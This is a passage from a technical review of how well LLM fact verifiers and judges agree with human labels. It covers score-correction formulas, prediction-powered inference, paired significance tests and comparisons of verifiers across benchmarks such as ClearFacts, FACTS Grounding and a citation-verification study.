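Verifiers that can read only a short text at a time split a long document into chunks and accept a claim if any one chunk supports it, so they may reject a claim that combines information from two chunks. When Godbole and Jia made the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck read documents in 500-token chunks, the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 84% to 63% on longer documents from a set of Wikipedia claims. A system that paraphrases and combines evidence can therefore get a lower score than an equally accurate one that copies.

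The four open verifiers that Lage and Ostermann compared also misjudged scores built from atomic facts. These are the FActScores that people and the verifiers gave to each system's biographies:

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
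| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |

All four verifiers ranked the systems correctly but understated the differences between them, as expected when J is below 1. Qwen's score was almost exactly right for InstructGPT but 19 points too low for PerplexityAI, so a verifier that scores one system accurately may not do so for another.

Lage and Ostermann then scored ten models with Olmo splitting the texts and Gemma verifying the facts. The scores were lower than the original FActScores (50.1 instead of 73.1 for GPT-4), but the models ranked in the same order and the correlation was above 0.99. The original scores in this comparison came from ChatGPT, not people, and their wide range, from 17 to 73, makes the order easy to reproduce.

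A total can also be roughly right because errors in opposite directions cancel. For *LLMpedia*, a person checked 99 verdicts by GPT-4.1 Nano, 33 for each of three labels, and judged 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 to have insufficient evidence. The person's supported total was only four higher than the model's, even though the person overturned between two and four of the model's 33 "supported" verdicts.

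The mix of labels in this balanced sample differs from that in the encyclopedia, where 68.4% of the verdicts on subjects covered by Wikipedia were "supported", 30.5% "insufficient" and 1.2% "refuted". With the encyclopedia's mix, overturning "supported" verdicts at the rate seen in the sample would lower the supported share by about 4 to 8 points, and correcting the other two labels could raise it by at most about 5. The audit therefore gives little assurance that errors cancel out in the published score. The person also saw each verdict before judging it, which may have raised agreement.

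### Correcting a score

If a verifier's error rates are known, they can be used to work back from its pass rate to the true one. Let $t$ be the share of facts that are truly supported, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. The verifier accepts a share $1-r$ of the supported facts and a share $a$ of the unsupported ones, so its pass rate $p$ is

$$p = t(1-r) + (1-t)a = a + t(1-r-a)$$

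Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{p-a}{1-r-a}$$

For A this is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.025 − 0.50) = 0.38 / 0.475 = 80%. For B it is (0.72 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.125 − 0.10) = 0.62 / 0.775 = 80%. Both results must match the true rate here because the error rates come from the same 1,000 facts. The formula is useful for unlabelled text. If A passes 78.5% of a new system's facts and B passes 56.5%, both results correspond to a true rate of 60%, provided the error rates are unchanged.

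In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They also point out that the same verifier can overstate one system's score and understate another's. The score is too high when the true rate is below $a/(a+r)$ and too low when it is above. This threshold is 95% for A and 44% for B.

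### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the error rates measured on labelled facts also apply to the facts being scored. Suppose B checks a second system whose true rate is also 80%, but which paraphrases more, so that B's false rejection rate rises from 12.5% to 20%. B now passes 66% of the facts, and correcting with the old error rates gives a score of 72%. The correction widens the apparent gap between the two equally good systems from 6 points to almost 8, because the formula divides that gap by J.

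Error rates can vary far more than this. In the ExpertQA data of Godbole and Jia, people rejected 22.1% of the claims from one system based on GPT-4, while the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rejected 74.8%. For a second system based on GPT-4, people rejected 11.7% and MiniCheck 16.7%. MiniCheck must therefore have falsely rejected at least 68% of the supported claims from the first system and at most 19% from the second. Some of the difference may come from errors in the human labels, which Godbole and Jia did not recheck.

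They also tested the correction directly. They measured the 7-billion MiniCheck's error rates on one system and used them to correct its estimates for five others, repeating this with each system in turn. The average error in the estimated share of unsupported claims, in percentage points, was:

| Source of the claims | No correction | Corrected with measured error rates | Cut-off adjusted to match people's pass rate |
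|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Answers from web passages (MARCO) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Descriptions of businesses (Yelp) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction made the estimates worse on three of the four sources. The average error was largest, at 65.6 points, on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries when the verifier's error rates were estimated on claims from GPT-3.5 Turbo. People had found only 0.8% of that system's claims unsupported, so the estimate of the false acceptance rate was based on very few examples. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the most accurate system.

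Adjusting the verifier's cut-off worked better. MiniCheck returns a probability that a claim is supported, and changing how high this must be for it to accept the claim can make its pass rate on the labelled system match the human pass rate. Choosing the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy, as Collot and colleagues suggest, raised the error on all four sources. A cut-off that separates supported from unsupported claims well may still give the wrong pass rate, so the choice depends on whether the user wants to compare systems or report an absolute score.

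Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction can even exaggerate a wrong ranking. Mistral Large judged whether answers to exam questions were correct. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with the same error rates for both systems widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each system removed the false certainty but left an interval more than 100 points wide.

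Fiedler advises reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, both with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the systems' scores shouldn't be corrected with shared error rates, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing them is safe. In mathematics, the interval included zero and the two models were almost tied, yet correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

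### Combining a small human sample with many verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the score without estimating the two error rates. People label a random sample of the facts being scored, and the verifier labels all of them. The difference between people's pass rate and the verifier's on the sample is then added to the verifier's overall pass rate:

$$\text{estimate} = p_{\text{all}} + (h_{\text{sample}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

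Here $p$ is the verifier's pass rate and $h$ is the human pass rate. If verifier A passes 88% of 100,000 facts, and on 200 sampled facts it passes 87% while people pass 79%, the estimated human pass rate for the full set is 88 − (87 − 79) = 80%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proved that such estimates come with valid confidence intervals whatever model supplies the predictions, though a better model makes the intervals narrower.

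With a poor model, the interval can be wider than the one from the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{estimate} = h_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and with $\lambda = 0$ the estimate does not use the verifier. The method uses the weight $\lambda$ that gives the narrowest interval, and this weight approaches 0 as $J$ does.

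The margins below come from applying the standard large-sample formulas to the running example. In it, people label 200 randomly chosen facts, the true rate is 80%, and the verifier produces so many verdicts that its pass rate has almost no sampling error.

| Method | 95% margin with A | 95% margin with B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Correction from error rates | ±7.7 | ±5.8 |
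| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.7 | ±4.7 |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 | ±4.0 |

With either verifier, correcting the score using the verifier's error rates gives a less precise estimate than averaging the 200 human labels alone. A random sample of that size contains only about 40 unsupported facts, so A's false acceptance rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. PPI++ with B is as precise as averaging about 380 human labels.

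A more accurate verifier, with both error rates at 5%, would reduce the correction's margin to ±3.4 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 Mini was accurate enough. Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points, but most users will need more because the true rate in that example is near zero, where the interval is cut off at one end.

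Prediction-powered inference can be biased if the human-labelled sample does not represent the facts being scored. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with a true rate of 50% and calibration sets with rates from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed, while the correction from error rates was not. But the simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, which the ExpertQA figures suggest is often unrealistic. Labelling a fresh random sample for each system avoids both problems but costs more. Even then, PPI++ overstated Gemma's lead in Fiedler's biology test, estimating 14.9 points when the true difference was 4.8, which fell outside its interval.

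### How many labelled facts a comparison needs

A comparison of two verifiers should use the same facts for both. A *paired test* uses only the facts on which exactly one verifier is right, because facts that both get right or both get wrong don't help determine which is better.

Suppose verifier C is right on 900 of 1,000 facts and D on 920. C alone is right on 30 facts and D alone on 50. If they were equally good, the 80 facts would split about evenly, and McNemar's test measures how unusual the actual split is:

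$$z = \frac{50-30}{\sqrt{50+30}} = 2.24$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. A test that treated the two results as coming from separate sets of facts would give z = 1.56, a probability of about 12%, and fail to detect the difference.

The same calculation works for the two judges that Sen Sharma and colleagues used. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different verdicts on nine of the 130 descriptions, and the published counts imply that Claude was right on six of them and GPT-5 on three. Two equally good judges would split nine disagreements at least this unevenly about half the time. The overall agreement figures are therefore too close to show which judge is better, although the judges' results on the eight non-matches look very different.

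The number of facts needed for a paired comparison is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference in accuracy and $d$ is the share of facts on which exactly one verifier is right. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True difference in accuracy | Facts needed if verdicts differ on 10% | Facts needed if verdicts differ on 20% |
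|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |

With two possible labels, exactly one verifier is right whenever their verdicts differ, so people need to label only the disputed facts to find out which verifier is more accurate overall. Users can estimate $d$, the share of disputed facts, by running both verifiers before any human labeling. If the verifiers' accuracies differ by 2 points and their verdicts differ on 10% of facts, people need to label about 200 facts instead of 2,000. However, labeling only the disputed facts doesn't provide the error rates needed to correct a score.

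Comparing false acceptance rates takes more labels, because only unsupported facts can be falsely accepted. Detecting a 5-point difference between two verifiers whose verdicts differ on 10% of unsupported facts requires about 310 such facts. If one in five facts is unsupported, this means labeling about 1,600 randomly chosen facts. Errors in the human labels raise the number further, by more than half if 10% of the labels are wrong at random.

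All of these figures are calculated as if facts were independent, but facts from the same text are not. If a search retrieves the wrong page for a biography, both verifiers may reject twenty of its facts for the same reason. A thousand facts from 30 biographies can therefore be much weaker evidence than a thousand from 300. Resampling whole texts instead of single facts, while keeping both verifiers' verdicts on each text together, gives an interval that better reflects this uncertainty.

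## Whether stronger models agree more with people

In 2023, the evidence suggested that stronger models agreed more with people within one model family, but not between families. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Flan-T5, an open model from Google. Each took a statement and ten retrieved Wikipedia passages as input and returned a probability that the statement was factual. The table gives the correlation between these probabilities and human labels, multiplied by 100.

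| Statements | 780 million parameters | 3 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 85.8 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| FM2, claims that players of a game wrote to fool each other | 61.6 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| Sentences that models completed | 75.4 | 75.8 | 74.9 |
| Sentences from model-written paragraphs | 55.6 | 65.8 | 66.8 |

Larger versions of the model agreed more with human judgements on three of the four sets. Most of the gain came between the small and middle versions, and the gain was largest on the harder sets.

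General capability predicted agreement with people less well across model families. When writing paragraphs, GPT-3.5 produced 37% factual sentences and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 only 10%, yet on FEVER GPT-3.5's verdicts correlated less well with the human labels (84.7 against 90.2). ChatGPT scored 84.3, partly because it answered only yes or no, which lowers a correlation. In accuracy, ChatGPT and Flan-T5 were within three points on all three Wikipedia test sets, and ChatGPT was ahead on one.

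Guan and colleagues also varied the passages. With only the correct passage, ChatGPT was slightly more accurate than Flan-T5 on FM2 (88.5% against 87.3%). When they added nine random passages, ChatGPT fell behind (83.5% against 85.8%). When they replaced the passage with a single false sentence that pointed to the wrong answer, ChatGPT still gave the true answer for 28% of the statements and Flan-T5 for 3%. ChatGPT's result is worse if the task is to check statements against a given source, because it answered from memory instead of from the source.

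### Thirteen verifiers on the same statements

In a much broader 2025 comparison, Seo and colleagues drew 1,749 statements, with their documents, from 14 datasets and balanced the two labels. A Llama model had first removed about 42% of the candidate statements as ambiguous or impossible to check on their own, and a word-overlap filter removed another 3% that nearly copied the document. The remaining statements are therefore clearer than the raw output of most splitters.

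The researchers then looked for faulty labels. They corrected 117 and set aside 159 ambiguous statements, which form a set called GrayFacts. The other 1,590 statements form a test set called ClearFacts. The thirteen verifiers were twelve general models and the specialist MiniCheck. The table leaves out four general models that helped find the faulty labels. For the other nine verifiers, it gives macro F1 before and after the clean-up, with no worked examples in the prompt.

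| Verifier | Before clean-up | ClearFacts | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1, 1 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3, 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4, 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5, 4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2, 5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6, 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 79.5 | 7, 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | 8, 8 |
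| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9, 9 |

The general models rank roughly as one would have expected from a broad benchmark in early 2025, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in front, but some of the gaps are too small to be reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, for example, are 0.6 points apart in macro F1. They gave different verdicts on 14.7% of the 1,590 statements, and by the formula for paired comparisons, the smallest difference in accuracy that a test of that size can reliably detect at that rate of disagreement is about 2.7 points.

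Seo and colleagues put nine worked examples in the prompt, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Adding them changed the scores as much as a better model would.

| Verifier | No examples | Nine examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |

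The 70-billion-parameter Llama with examples came within a point of o1 without them. The choice of examples made little difference. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was evidently the only general model that got worse with examples. Its score fell on most of the material, including a drop of about eight points on scientific claims.

The examples also made the verifiers stricter on ambiguous statements. In GrayFacts, the share of these that o1 accepted fell from about 86% without examples to about 60% with them, and GPT-4o's share fell from 85% to 62%. A likely explanation is that examples show how much a reader may infer before a statement stops counting as supported, which a short instruction does not specify.

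### How many inferences a verdict needs

MiniCheck matched much larger models on ClearFacts overall, but how it compared with them varied widely by kind of material. Seo and colleagues divided the test set by origin. AggreFact pools eleven datasets, mostly of summaries and answers that models wrote from documents. Hover contains claims that can be checked only by combining several Wikipedia articles. CoverBench contains complex claims about material such as financial tables and structured data. In the researchers' summary, o1 with examples leads MiniCheck by 3 points on AggreFact, 10 on Hover and 16 on CoverBench. The leads below come from their appendix, which breaks the scores down further.

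| Lead of o1 over MiniCheck, in points of macro F1 | AggreFact | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, original labels | −4.3 | 4.3 | 17.8 |
| No examples, ClearFacts | −1.3 | 7.8 | 21.9 |
| Nine examples, original labels | 3.0 | 9.8 | 16.4 |
| Nine examples, ClearFacts | 4.2 | 11.1 | 18.5 |

On AggreFact, MiniCheck, the specialist model with 7 billion parameters, scores within a few points of o1, above or below it depending on the prompt and the labels. On CoverBench, it trails o1 by at least 16 points in every comparison. Choosing MiniCheck over o1 would therefore lose little accuracy when checking summaries of single articles, but a great deal when checking statements about company accounts.

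The accuracy gap between strong and weak models widens as verdicts take more steps of inference, because errors accumulate. Suppose a strong verifier gets each step right 98% of the time and a weak one 94%, and a verdict is right only if every step is. The gap is 4 points on one-step verdicts. On four-step verdicts, the strong verifier is right 92% of the time and the weak one 78%, a gap of 14 points. Real steps are not independent, and two mistakes can cancel out, but the pattern is close to the one in the table.

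Part of the weakness comes from training rather than size. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a standard set of 57,000 entailment examples, then repeated the training with 25,200 synthetic examples added. To build the synthetic examples, they had a model extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, ask a question about it, and answer the question from another article. They repeated these steps to form chains, and created unsupported statements by removing some of the documents or altering a detail. The added examples raised the model's score from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover, but only from 80.8 to 81.1 on AggreFact. The small model then scored almost as high as o1 prompted without examples on Hover, but remained well behind it on CoverBench.

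This fine-tuned model scored 83.8 overall whether or not it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning still helps people see why the model rejected a statement.

### Whether the relabelling favoured large models

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place when Seo and colleagues cleaned up the labels, so it matters how they did it. They first ran four large models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 405-billion Llama 3.1) on every statement. They treated a label as suspect only if at least one model disagreed with it, which happened for about 40% of statements. GPT-4o Mini then screened the models' reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the document, which left 344 statements. Two of the paper's authors read each one alongside a model's reasoning and decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether any of it was debatable.

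| Outcome for the 344 statements | Number |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous, moved to GrayFacts | 159 |
| Original label wrong, corrected | 117 |
| Model wrong, original label kept | 68 |

Like the re-check by Nahum and colleagues, this procedure can correct a label only to match a model's verdict, so it misses mistakes that annotators and models share. The readers also saw a model's argument before forming their own view, which may have swayed them in close cases. In the first round, the two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the statements.

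All nine verifiers in the ranking scored higher after the clean-up, with o1 gaining 12.7 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10.0 and MiniCheck 7.8. Perhaps o1 gained more than the other two because it had been right more often when it disagreed with the old labels. It may also have gained more because it resembles the four models that chose which labels to examine, one of which, o3-mini, is a reasoning model from the same developer. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

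There are some reasons to trust the clean-up. Both readers had to agree before a label changed, they sided against the model in 68 cases, and the four models that flagged the labels are not in the ranking. Most of the corrections changed "not supported" to "supported", which fits the earlier finding from FEVER that annotators often overlook evidence. On the original labels and without examples, o1 and MiniCheck were practically tied (72.7 and 73.4), so o1's overall lead depends on the new labels, but it already had its advantage on CoverBench and Hover with the original ones.

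The scores on GrayFacts need more caution because of how its statements were selected. A statement could enter the dataset only if at least one of four large models had disagreed with its original label, and that label then served as the right answer. Models that judge statements much as those four do were therefore bound to score low. o1 scored 9.4, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 13.5 and MiniCheck 30.9. Seo and colleagues call this order unintuitive and suggest that the source datasets label ambiguous cases by different conventions. But ambiguity alone can't explain a score of 9.4, since tossing a coin would score between 33 and 50.

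The acceptance rates support this reading. Because o1 accepted 86% of the statements, it could score as low as 9.4 only if nearly all the labels were "not supported". MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the two best scores, each accepted about 56%. GrayFacts is useful as a collection of hard cases, but it is not evidence that small models handle ambiguity better than large ones. One of its cases depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club, which some readers know and others don't.

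### Citation checks across a 49-fold range in cost

A more recent test, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), found little connection between a model's price and its agreement with people. Leung, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC generated a long report on 25 topics, including beekeeping and black holes, in which each claim cites a web page. They then altered about 60% of the claims in one or more of 19 ways, such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect, or citing the wrong page. One altered claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

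The report contains 624 claim-citation pairs. Eight models each made two decisions per pair, whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts, for a total of 1,248 decisions per model. The cost column below gives the estimated cost per decision as a multiple of the cheapest model's, at June 2026 prices. The last two columns give error rates, which the paper shows mainly in a chart. The rates here were calculated from the published F1 and kappa and the 18.4% of claims that the reference labels count as supported.

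| Judge | Cost | Relevance F1 | Support F1 (95% interval) | Support kappa | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 0.590 | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 0.653 | 19% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 0.649 | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 0.580 | 18% | 14% |
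| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 0.632 | 20% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 0.615 | 45% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 0.675 | 37% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 0.701 | 33% | 3% |

GPT-5-mini had the best F1 score for relevance, at about a twenty-third of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6. But these F1 scores count only the "relevant" label, which applied to 79.3% of the pairs, so a judge that called every page relevant would score 0.885. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini did better than that. GPT-5-mini also had the highest kappa, a measure on which calling every page relevant would score zero. Its kappa was 0.636, compared with 0.551 for Claude Opus 4.6.

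The eight judges' intervals on factual support all overlap one another, but that doesn't establish Leung and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are statistically indistinguishable. All eight judged the same pairs, so a paired test can still find differences between them. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on about 52 pairs and GPT-5.4-mini on about 92. Even if the two never erred on the same pair, the assumption least favourable to finding a difference, McNemar's test gives a z of about 3.3. A difference that large would seldom arise by chance if the pairs were independent, though claims on the same topic probably aren't.

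Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer errors, but it is not the best choice for every purpose. Most of the claims were unsupported, so being strict lowers a judge's error count. Two of the cheaper models have the highest balanced accuracy, the measure that Collot and colleagues recommend for comparing systems: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scores about 0.86 and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 0.85, against 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6. A publisher who wants to let almost no false citations through would prefer Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

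The judges erred mainly by being too strict. On relevance, all eight passed between 42.9% and 72.0% of pairs, fewer than were relevant according to the reference labels. On factual support, they caught at least 86% of altered claims of each type, and most of their mistakes were rejections of claims that the page did support. Larger models within a family tended to be stricter. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rejected 19% of supported claims and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 45%, and both of the larger Claude models rejected far more than Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models may reject claims over small gaps between claim and source that the person who settled the labels let pass, but the data are not enough to show who was right.

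The reference labels are the weakest part of the design. Six models voted on each decision, and a human then reviewed the results. The models were unanimous on 870 of the 1,248 decisions, and the reviewer confirmed them. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the six, so on those 870 decisions either could differ from the reference label only by changing its earlier vote. These two models also ranked first as judges, one on relevance and the other on factual support. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap between voters and judges does not explain their findings, because one of the two models is cheap and the other expensive.

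That argument holds for the general conclusion, but not for the two first places. Among the six judges that had no part in the labels, price is still a poor guide to agreement with those labels. On relevance, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest kappa of the six, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs more than five times as much, has the lowest. On factual support, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the best of the six, followed by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at about a seventeenth of its cost.

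On the 378 decisions that had divided the six voting models, the ranking changed again. GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, with 0.832, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 0.420. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini moved from sixth place to first with 0.780, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 0.672. This selection puts the voting models at a disadvantage, because it includes a decision only if at least one of them disagreed with the others. All the claims come from a single report, so the ranking might differ for another text.

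*Peerify* (2026) provides a small independent check on two of these models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which separately labelled 800 atomic claims from reviews of scientific papers. Where the models disagreed, a person decided the label without knowing which model had given which. The person agreed with GPT-5-mini about 49% of the time, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 41%, and with neither about 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was again the stricter of the two, and it costs about 14 times as much per decision by the PwC cost index.

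### Tasks close to the human ceiling

Some checks are so easy that a small model agrees with people almost as often as people agree with one another. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a human-written image description into atomic claims and used a verifier to decide whether a model's caption of the same image supported, contradicted or omitted each one. The verifier never saw the image, so this is an entailment check with the caption as the source.

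| Verifier | Kappa with people | F1 on "contradicted" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| A second person | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The models rank as expected, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scores only 0.03 higher than Qwen3-8B despite being many times larger. If the three labels were about equally common, that gain corresponds to roughly seven of the 347 judgements in the test. It would be hard to justify the larger model on this evidence, and Hu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to supply the training signal for their captioning system. They also labelled the 347 judgements themselves, so the high agreement between annotators may partly reflect a shared understanding that outside annotators would lack.

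Low agreement between human annotators can also hide differences between models. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, studied a related task in Czech and Slovak, in which two people and a range of models marked the shortest passages of a text that support a claim. Agreement with the annotators rose from small to medium-sized models and then levelled off. DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion parameters, did no better than models with 14 to 32 billion.

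But the two annotators' own selections of evidence overlapped with an F1 of only 48, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 56 with one of them. When people differ this much over which words count as evidence, there is no single human answer for a better model to move closer to. For each model, the comparison also leaves out any of the 186 texts where it failed to copy its evidence correctly, which for some models was more than half.

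### What the prompt contributes

The wording of a judge's prompt can matter more than the choice of model, as tests for FACTS Grounding show. In this Google benchmark, models answer questions from a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and a judge passes an answer only if the document supports every claim in it. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), who had to pick judges for the benchmark's public ranking, compared three judges with human labels on 402 answers in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, using seven prompts for each judge.

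| Judge | Worst prompt (macro F1) | Best prompt (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.8 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 69.7 |

With their best prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored within two points of one another, but the choice of prompt changed each model's score by more than 20 points. No single prompt suited all three. The prompt that worked best for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which asks for a structured list of verdicts, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of only 56.0.

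The prompts mainly changed how strict the judges were. When GPT-4o gave one overall verdict, it passed 94% of the answers that people had failed. When the prompt made it check its verdicts a second time, it passed only 18% of those answers but failed 39% of the good ones. The test set had only about 60 bad answers, so the lead of the best of the seven prompts is probably partly luck.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for the second version of the benchmark, with newer models and 320 answers. Newer generations scored higher with the same prompt. GPT-5 scored 61.8, compared with 59.7 for GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.9, compared with 56.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Size made no visible difference within the newest generation. With each model's better prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.3, GPT-5 65.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.9.

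Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges and averaged their scores, because models tend to favour their own answers and a judge from a single developer could bias the ranking. None of these judges agrees closely with people. A long answer should fail if any of its claims is unsupported, so a judge has many chances to make a mistake.

Others have also chosen judges by comparing them with people rather than by general strength. For *DocScope*, a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose Qwen3.6-Plus to check facts and GPT-5.5 to check regions of a page. When tested on the same benchmark, Qwen3.6-Plus answered 66.8% of the questions correctly, 12 percentage points below the best model.

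### Why the studies disagree

Stronger models have more room to improve on CoverBench than in the caption study, where claims are easier to check. In the caption study, the verifier only has to find a detail in one short text that matches or conflicts with a plain claim. An 8-billion-parameter model can do this, and the agreement between annotators suggests that a better model could gain at most a few hundredths of kappa. Checking a CoverBench claim can require finding several figures in a table and calculating with them. The specialist scored about 60 on that benchmark, and o1 scored about 18 points higher.

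In the citation benchmark, the definitions matter more than the length of the reasoning. Its relevance criteria include whether the page provides supporting information for the claim, which overlaps with the separate question about factual support. Leung and colleagues found that judges disagreed most often about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim. A judge that fails such a page and a reviewer who passes it have each followed a reasonable reading of the instruction. More capability doesn't help a model guess which reading the reviewer had in mind, but a clearer definition or a few worked examples would, and both cost less than a larger model.

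The number of labels also matters, because a two-label test can make models look nearly equal when a three-label test would show a large difference. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), three open models sorted scientific claims into supported, contradicted and not enough evidence, using the same five retrieved sentences. Qwen3 found 80% of the contradicted claims, Llama 3.1 39% and Mistral 27%. Llama 3.1 often wrongly answered that there was not enough evidence. Mistral labelled 57 contradicted claims as supported, while Qwen3 did so only twice. Merging "contradicted" with "not enough evidence" would erase much of Llama 3.1's disadvantage, because its "not enough evidence" answers to contradicted claims would count as correct, but Mistral's 57 errors would still count as errors.

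Someone choosing a verifier can check for these conditions by having two people label a small sample of the material to be verified. If the two agree with each other much more often than a cheap model agrees with them, there is room for improvement. Reading the disputed facts then shows whether the model made mistakes in a chain of inferences or applied a different standard for support than the people did. A stronger model is worth trying in the first case, while in the second the prompt is the first thing to change.

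Models from the second half of 2026 may change these comparisons, but there is little evidence on them yet. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) includes GPT-6-Luna-Decisions and GPT-6.1-Sol. It has judge models rate replies in contact-centre conversations and measures their agreement with two reference models, one of them GPT-6.1-Sol, rather than with people. The two reference models had an agreement score of only 0.62 with each other, although they ranked the other judges in almost the same order. A newer model could well do better on claims like those in CoverBench, where o1 fell about a fifth short of the maximum score.

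## Checking facts that depend on earlier conversation

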